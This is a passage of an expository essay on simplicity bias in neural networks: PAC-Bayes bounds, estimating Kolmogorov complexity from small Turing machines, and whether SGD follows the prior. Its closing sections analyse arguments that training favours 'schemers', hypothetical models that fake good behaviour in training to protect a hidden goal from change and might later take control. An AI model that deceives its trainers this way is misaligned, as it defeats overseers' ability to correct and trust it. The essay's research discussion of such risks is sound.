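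As Valle Pérez and colleagues say, the coding argument shows only that if a network is biased, so that some functions are much more probable than others, the probable ones must be simple. The bias itself is an experimental result, and the direct evidence for it comes from a very small network. For a larger network that classifies images, they sampled 250 settings of the weights, recorded the labels that each gave to 1,000 images, and estimated the probabilities indirectly. Simpler labelings were again more probable.

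### From the prior to a bound on errors

The probability that a network with random weights computes a given function is the prior over functions. It can give a guarantee about test error through PAC-Bayes theory, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". Let U be the set of functions that get all m training examples right, and P(U) the probability that a network with random weights computes one of them. Suppose training picks a function from U with probability proportional to the prior. With confidence 1 − δ, its average error ε on new examples then satisfies

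−ln(1 − ε) ≤ (ln(1/P(U)) + ln(2m/δ)) / (m − 1).

For 10,000 examples, ln(1/P(U)) = 500 and 95% confidence, the right-hand side is (500 + ln 400,000)/9,999 ≈ 0.0513, so the error is at most about 5.0%. The bound is this low even though P(U) is only e^−500, or about 10^−217, because a function that is wrong 5% of the time is far less likely than that to get 10,000 random examples right. Its probability of doing so is 0.95^10,000, or about e^−513. If the prior treated all labelings equally, P(U) would be 2^−10,000, and the same formula would allow an error of just over 50%, which is no better than guessing.

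Kolmogorov complexity does not appear in this bound. Simplicity matters only because it may explain why P(U) is fairly large for real data, which tend to be structured. A prior that favoured complicated functions would give an equally good guarantee if the correct labels were complicated in the way that prior favoured.

Valle Pérez and colleagues computed the bound for networks trained on 10,000 images to separate two groups of classes. For a convolutional network, the usual type for images, the bound was 13.4% on handwritten digits, and the actual error was 2.3%. The figures were 17.5% and 7.1% for pictures of clothing, and 48.5% and 32.0% for colour photographs of animals and vehicles. The bounds are loose but rank the tasks correctly by error, and they rose as expected when some of the training labels were replaced at random. They also depend on the spread of the random weights. With the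 spread that Valle Pérez and colleagues measured in trained networks, all the bounds were above 50%.

Networks learn by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error. The guarantee also depends on the paper's informal assumption that this method samples almost uniformly from the weights that fit all the training data. Whether it does is an empirical question.

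### Estimating complexity from frequency

The coding theorem can also be used to estimate complexity from probability. This would help most with short strings. Compressors are of little use below about 100 bits, according to *Algorithmic complexity for psychology* (2014), partly because a compressed file has to include instructions for decompressing it. *On the Kolmogorov-Chaitin Complexity for short sequences* (Delahaye and Zenil, 2007) proposed running a large number of small programs and counting how often each string comes out. This approach, later called the coding theorem method, estimates K(x) as −log₂ of x's frequency.

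The programs are Turing machines, which move along a tape of 0s and 1s and follow a table of rules. For each internal state and tape symbol, the table specifies what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next, or whether to halt. With n states there are (4n + 2)^(2n) possible tables. *Correspondence and Independence of Numerical Evaluations of Algorithmic Information Measures* (Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues, 2012) reports 11,019,960,576 tables for four states and 26,559,922,791,424 for five. A four-state machine that has not halted after 107 steps never will, so the count of halting four-state machines is exact. No such limit was known for five states, so the researchers stopped those machines after 500 steps.

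Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues (2012) used symmetries so that they had to generate only 4/11 of the five-state machines. The run took 18 days on 25 processors and produced 99,608 different strings, including every string of up to 11 bits. The values below are from their paper, *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines*.

| String | Share of halting machines | Estimated K, in bits |
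|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1750 | 2.51 |
| 00 | 0.0996 | 3.33 |
| 000 | 0.0237 | 5.40 |
| 010 | 0.0220 | 5.51 |
| 0000 | 0.0041 | 7.93 |
| 0001 | 0.0034 | 8.19 |
| 101101110011 | about 2 × 10^−10 | 32.11 |

The order mostly matches intuition. Among seven-bit strings, 0000000 is ranked simplest, 0101010 is near it, and 0001011 is in the most complex group. The absolute values are less meaningful, since a 12-bit string gets an estimated complexity of 32 bits.

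Estimates for rare strings are also less reliable. In a sample of 12 billion machines that ran for up to 5,000 steps, only 50 halted after step 500, or fewer than 2 in 100 million of those that halted. This fraction is negligible compared with the frequencies of common strings but larger than those of the rarest ones.

Vitányi (2020), in *How Incomputable Is Kolmogorov Complexity?*, calls the approach "only suggestive". His main objection is the size of the constant in the coding theorem. He puts it at much more than 100 bits, and most of the complexities in question at below 20. He also objects that nobody has shown that the machines are a suitable reference for Kolmogorov complexity, since the invariance theorem fails for some universal machines. His third objection is that the weights the method seems to give to machines add up to infinity, but this does not affect the published frequencies,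 which are shares of a finite number of machines and add up to 1.

The finite number of rule tables causes a different problem. A map from five-state rule tables to strings is an ordinary computable map once the cut-off is fixed, so only the upper bound on probability applies to it. A string that appears often must have a short description, up to a constant, but a rare string may have one too. For example, a string of 1,000 zeros is very simple but never appears, because no string in the five-state results is longer than 49 bits.

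In *A Review of Methods for Estimating Algorithmic Complexity*, Zenil (2020) replied to Vitányi that he does not claim the method controls the constant. The method assumes that the constant is too small to upset the ranking, and this assumption is tested by changing the machines. For the 1,832 strings that both the four-state and five-state machines produced, the two estimates differed by at most about 5 bits. Cellular automata and tag systems, two quite different models of computation, ranked the common strings similarly. The estimates also rise with the number of instructions in the smallest machine that prints a string, from 2.5 bits for one instruction to 37.6 for ten. Zenil argues that the method would fail only for artificial machines designed to make it fail.

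The best evidence here is the agreement between different models, which supports the ranking of common strings. The instruction counts add less because they come from the same collection of machines as the frequencies. None of this evidence measures how far the estimates are from the true K(x), and the gap could be large even if all the simple models agree. *Algorithmic complexity for psychology* recommends the method but acknowledges that different Turing machines can give short strings different values or even rank them in different orders.

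Zenil also applies the objection to compression. Vitányi defends compression for natural data by assuming that such data contain nothing like the digits of π. A Lempel–Ziv compressor finds repetitions but misses the rule behind a sequence such as 123456789101112…, which a very short program can print. This is a fair criticism of K̃ as a measure of complexity, and it also applies to the simplicity-bias experiments. Dingle and colleagues had cited the results on short strings as a reason to hope that the unknown constants have little effect in small systems.

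## Trained neural networks: generalization and the dispute over scheming

The bound on a neural network's test error assumed that training picks one of the functions that fit the data, each with probability proportional to its prior probability. If real training does this, the simplicity bias of random networks could explain why trained ones generalize. Some arguments about whether advanced AI systems would scheme rely on a similar assumption.

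### Does training follow the prior?

*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) compares two probabilities for a function f and a training set S. The first is the probability that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), started from random weights, ends at a network that computes f. The second, the Bayesian posterior, is the probability that a network with random weights computes f, given that it gets every example in S right. For functions that fit S, the posterior is P(f)/P(S), where P(f) is the prior probability of f and P(S) is the total prior probability of all functions that fit S. The posterior therefore ranks these functions in the same order as the prior.

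They identified each function by its labels on a small test set, usually of 100 images. Each image had two possible labels, so 2^100 (about 10^30) functions fit the training data equally well. To estimate the first probability, they trained between 10,000 and a million networks, stopped each one when it first made no training errors, and counted how often each set of test labels appeared.

They could not estimate the second in the same way, because almost no random network labels 10,000 images correctly. Instead they used a Gaussian process, the distribution over functions that random networks approach as their layers become infinitely wide. They could sample from it directly when they measured training error by squared error, but they needed a further approximation for cross-entropy, the more common measure in classification.

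The main experiment trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell odd from even handwritten digits. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability under both SGD and the Gaussian process, and the two probabilities of each function typically differed by less than a factor of ten. The functions that appeared in both samples covered 97.7% of the probability under SGD and 99.96% under the Gaussian process. The two probabilities were also clearly correlated for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, a recurrent network on film reviews, a network on a small set of ionosphere data, and four variants of SGD.

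The agreement was much worse when Mingard and colleagues randomized 20% of the training labels. SGD's average test error was then 13.4%, against 5.8% for the Gaussian process. The functions that both methods found still had 99.3% of the posterior probability but only 24.3% of the probability under SGD, which means that SGD also found many functions that the Gaussian process did not.

Their explanation is that a strong prior bias makes some functions occupy regions of weight space many orders of magnitude larger than those of other functions. Almost any search tends to end up in those larger regions, even if it does not sample fairly. With a weaker bias, the details of the search matter more. The argument is heuristic, but it fits the finding that the two probabilities agreed better as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images.

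Later work tests the related "volume hypothesis", that solutions which generalize well take up more of weight space. If so, drawing random weights until some fit the data should work about as well as gradient descent. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) points out that it did in early experiments, but that those experiments used very simple tasks. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) studied matrix factorization, a common simplified model of a network. They proved that random sampling generalizes better as the model gets deeper, but worse as it gets wider, eventually becoming inferior to gradient descent.

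Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, noticed that experiments with conflicting results had used training sets of different sizes. In their own tests on networks with binary weights, the advantage of gradient descent over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew. The prior therefore seems a better guide to training when there are many examples and their labels follow a learnable pattern.

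### Changing the prior

Even perfect agreement with the prior would not show that the prior's simplicity bias causes networks to generalize. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, tested whether it does by changing the bias. They used networks with tanh activations, whose behaviour depends on the spread of the random initial weights. A small spread puts the network in an "ordered" regime, and a large one puts it in a "chaotic" regime, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer and the simplicity bias weakens.

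The networks had ten layers and took seven-bit inputs. They were trained on 64 of the 128 possible inputs until they made no errors on them, then tested on the other 64. On simple target functions, networks with a weight spread of 8 made far more test errors than networks with a spread of 1. On very complex targets, both did badly. A learner that chose at random among the 2^64 functions that fit the training data did no better than guessing.

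The chaotic networks were still strongly biased toward simple functions. Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. This bias was too weak to offset the growth in the number of functions of complexity K, which is roughly proportional to 2^K. If each function has probability proportional to 2^−K, the two factors cancel, and every level of complexity has about the same total probability. If the probabilities are proportional to 2^−αK, the total at level K is proportional to 2^((1−α)K). For α = 0.8, a level 100 bits higher has 2^20, or about a million, times the total probability, although each function there is far less likely.

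In the ordered networks, the total was nearly constant across levels of complexity. According to the abstract, the bias "exactly counteracts" the growth in the number of functions. This claim is stronger than the measurements support, because they rely on an approximate complexity K̃ and a finite sample.

A larger weight spread might also harm training in some other way. To check this, the researchers predicted the complexity of the learned functions from the prior and the data alone. They multiplied the prior at each complexity by (1 − ε)^m, the probability that a function with error rate ε fits all m training examples. The predictions captured the main trends for both kinds of network, across several targets and training-set sizes, so a training problem probably did not cause most of the difference.

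### Objections to the simplicity explanation

Mingard and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that the simplicity-bias bound does not imply that a network is biased, since a uniform distribution over functions also satisfies it. The evidence for the bias is mostly experimental, but there are proofs for special cases. Mingard and colleagues cite an earlier result that infinitely wide networks with the common ReLU activation favour functions that give nearly all inputs the same label, and that adding layers strengthens this tendency. Such functions are simple, but many other simple functions divide their inputs more evenly between labels.

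Another objection is that Lempel–Ziv size is only one measure of complexity. On the Boolean problems, other measures gave similar results. For images, the 2025 study switched to the critical sample ratio, the share of inputs that have a differently classified point close by. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, argue that there is still no broadly applicable measure. For the one they propose, they fit a polynomial to a network's output along a line between two data points, then average the polynomial's degree, weighted by its coefficients, over many such lines. In 27 training set-ups of an image classifier, this measure tracked the gap between training and test accuracy better than the alternatives they tried. The size of the weights, another popular measure, correlated with the gap in the wrong direction. A result about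 one kind of simplicity therefore may not hold for another.

The clearest tests also used tiny Boolean problems. Mingard and colleagues again found that a wider spread of initial weights, or more layers, increased test error on handwritten digits and colour photographs. For the digits, they showed that the wider spread also shifted the prior towards complex functions. But these systems were too large to repeat the calculation that had separated the effect of the prior from that of training, so the image results are consistent with the explanation but are a weaker test of it.

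Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*. Classical learning theory guarantees a small gap between training and test error if the class of models is simple, in the sense that it can't fit arbitrary data. Modern networks can fit even random labels, so the guarantee doesn't apply. According to newer explanations, training picks a simple model from this huge class. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that they know of no comparable theorem connecting the simplicity of an individual model to good generalization. The classical guarantee would hold even for a small class of very complicated models, and a simple model may be wrong. Claiming that simple models predict well requires an assumption about the data.

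The natural reply is the PAC-Bayes bound, which is tighter when the functions that fit the training data have a higher total prior probability. Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss related bounds and answer that these are tight only if the prior suits the problem. That is true, but researchers can check the match by computing the bound on the training data, so they need not simply assume it for a given dataset. The bound does not explain why the prior of an ordinary network suits photographs or film reviews. Perhaps the world is simple, people collect and label data in ways that create simple patterns, or particular domains such as images have a structure that networks happen to exploit. The last explanation seems the most testable, though accepting it would mean giving up on a general principle.

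A preference for simple rules can also mislead a network. One that has to tell water birds from land birds may learn to look for water in the background. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) model the network as choosing the rule that minimizes the total number of bits needed to describe the rule and to correct its predictions on N examples. If the correct rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the shortcut but saves 0.1 bits of correction per example, it has the smaller total once N exceeds 10,000. In their experiments with coloured and watermarked digits, networks changed which features they relied on in the order this model predicts.

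### Proofs about network weights

The ideal result would be a coding theorem for networks, showing that random weights produce a function f with probability close to 2^−K(f). Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves a related result for looped transformers, which apply the same layers repeatedly and can therefore run any program. If the weights have fixed precision, the smallest total weight size needed to compute f, in suitable units, approaches K(f)/log₂ K(f) as K(f) grows.

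The logarithm appears because the positions of the nonzero weights can store information. Choosing one position in a large matrix encodes a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of the matrix's size, so a program of n bits needs only about n/log₂ n nonzero weights. Conversely, a program of about n bits can describe any such network by listing where its nonzero weights are.

This connects simplicity with weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks the weights during training. But the theorem is about the best possible network, which training may not find, and it doesn't carry over to random weights. Musat considers weights drawn independently as the network grows without limit. He shows that if the expected number of nonzero weights also grows without limit, the probability of a small total weight size goes to zero. If that number stays finite, almost all the networks never output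 anything. He leaves open whether the first case could still give a useful prior over programs.

In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) construct a prior over a transformer's weights by translating programs into weights and giving each translated program a probability based on its length. With this prior, minimizing the combined length of the model and the data encoded with it compresses any dataset optimally, up to a constant, as the transformer's size limits grow. This shows that a suitable prior exists, but not that ordinary networks have it. The researchers also built a practical training objective that favoured a simple, hand-made solution to a test problem, but standard optimizers failed to find such a solution from random starting weights.

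### The argument that training favours schemers

Evan Hubinger presented the simplicity argument for scheming in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022). He compared three models that behave equally well in training for different reasons. The first has human values as its own goal. The second has a goal that points to whatever its trainers want. The third, the schemer, has some other goal and behaves well because it has inferred that this will protect its goal from being changed. Human values take a long description, and even a pointer to them takes some bits. The schemer can have a very simple long-term goal and derive the right behaviour by reasoning. If training favours simplicity, it may therefore favour the schemer.

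Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) also examines a counting argument. According to this argument, only a few goals lead directly to the behaviour that training rewards, but many long-term goals give a model a reason to fake that behaviour. Among the possible models that do well in training, schemers therefore outnumber non-schemers. In the strict version, this makes training likely to produce a schemer. Carlsmith gives more weight to a looser version, in which the number and variety of possible schemers are a reason to take that outcome seriously.

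Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would prove that networks can't generalize. Of the functions that fit the training data, far more fail on new data than succeed, yet trained networks usually succeed. Hubinger replied that one should count parameter settings, not functions.

Suppose a rule of 500 bits produces all the labels in a training set of 10,000 random-looking bits. Under a prior that gives a description of n bits a weight of 2^−n, the rule has weight 2^−500. A function that stores the labels needs about 10,000 bits, plus one more for each further input on which its answer is arbitrary. With t such inputs, there are 2^t such functions, each with weight 2^−(10,000+t), so their total weight is only 2^−10,000. Belrose and Pope are right that the number of functions alone is not enough to support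 a conclusion, but their example does not refute an argument that weights the functions in this way.

The same weighting applies to goals. A goal that takes d extra bits to describe has 2^−d times the weight, so 2^d such goals (about a million when d = 20) together weigh as much as one goal without the extra bits. The number of possible schemers and the simplicity of their goals therefore contribute to the same sum, and an advocate can't count them as two independent reasons to expect scheming.

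To see what the sum depends on, suppose that the models differ only in their goals and in what they need for scheming. Let 2^−a be the total weight of the goals that lead to good behaviour without scheming. Let s be the number of extra bits needed to make a model plan for the long term and act on its knowledge of training, and let q be the share of all goals, by weight, that would then lead it to scheme. The odds of a schemer are

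q × 2^(a − s) to 1.

Nobody has measured q, a or s. If q = 1/2, a = 30 and s = 20, the odds are 512 to 1 in favour of schemers. If a is 10 instead, the odds are 2,048 to 1 against them.

Advocates can argue that s is small, because a capable model already knows how to plan and what training is, and that q is large, because so many goals benefit from power. Sceptics can argue that a is also small, because a model that understands its trainers already has a concept of what they want, so its goal may need only a short pointer to that concept. Carlsmith suspected for this reason that schemers' simplicity advantage is slight. He also considered models that care only about reward in the current task, which do well in training without any long-term goal. These models belong on the non-scheming side of the sum and could further reduce a.

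### What the coding theorem can contribute

The coding theorem does not give these numbers. Its unknown constant may be hundreds of bits, while the two examples above differ by only 20. For ordinary networks, only the upper bound on probability is available, so a simple function may still be very rare. Even a proof that the simplest schemer is simpler than any honest model would not show that random weights are more likely to produce that schemer than an honest model.

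The theorem also doesn't determine the relative probability of honest and scheming models that behave identically in training. Their correct training outputs can be treated as one long string x. Honest and scheming programs that print x both contribute to m(x), and by the theorem, their total contribution is about 2^−K(x). How that total divides between them depends on what the programs would do outside training, or on why they do what they do.

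Many schemers together can have a large total weight even if each one is complicated. The theorem guarantees a short program when many long ones print the same string, but schemers with different goals may eventually act differently and so print different strings. The counting argument can therefore hold even if the simplicity argument fails, but for the same reason the theorem can't turn one argument into the other.

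The evidence that SGD follows the prior comes mostly from small classification tasks whose test examples resemble the training examples. Scheming concerns behaviour in situations that may never occur in training, such as a real opportunity to take control. It also concerns systems that learn through long sequences of actions and rewards. Mingard and colleagues themselves suggest that much of the recent progress in large models such as GPT-4 comes from biases that the optimizer adds to the simplicity bias of the initial network.

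Small differences in training performance could also outweigh a difference in simplicity. In the two-cost model of Marty and colleagues, a schemer that needs an extra 0.001 bits per example, perhaps because it sometimes reasons badly about how to appear honest, has a 1,000-bit disadvantage after a million examples, which would far outweigh a 30-bit advantage in simplicity. But the same calculation can favour schemers if the training signal sometimes rewards behaviour that the trainers don't want, because an honest model then loses reward and a schemer that aims to score well does not.

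Belrose and Pope's deeper objection is that a network may have no separate component that holds its goal. If its behaviour comes from many learned, situation-dependent tendencies, there may be no short goal for a simplicity prior to favour, and a and s may not correspond to anything in the network. Advocates can answer that training on long and difficult tasks creates pressure towards consistent planning, whatever form the goal takes internally. In that case the order of learning may matter more than the prior. As Hubinger pointed out, a model that acquires an unintended long-term goal before it understands its training could start to behave well to protect that goal, and training would then have little reason to change it. A model that acquires the intended goal first might never become a schemer, even if schemers have most of the prior weight.
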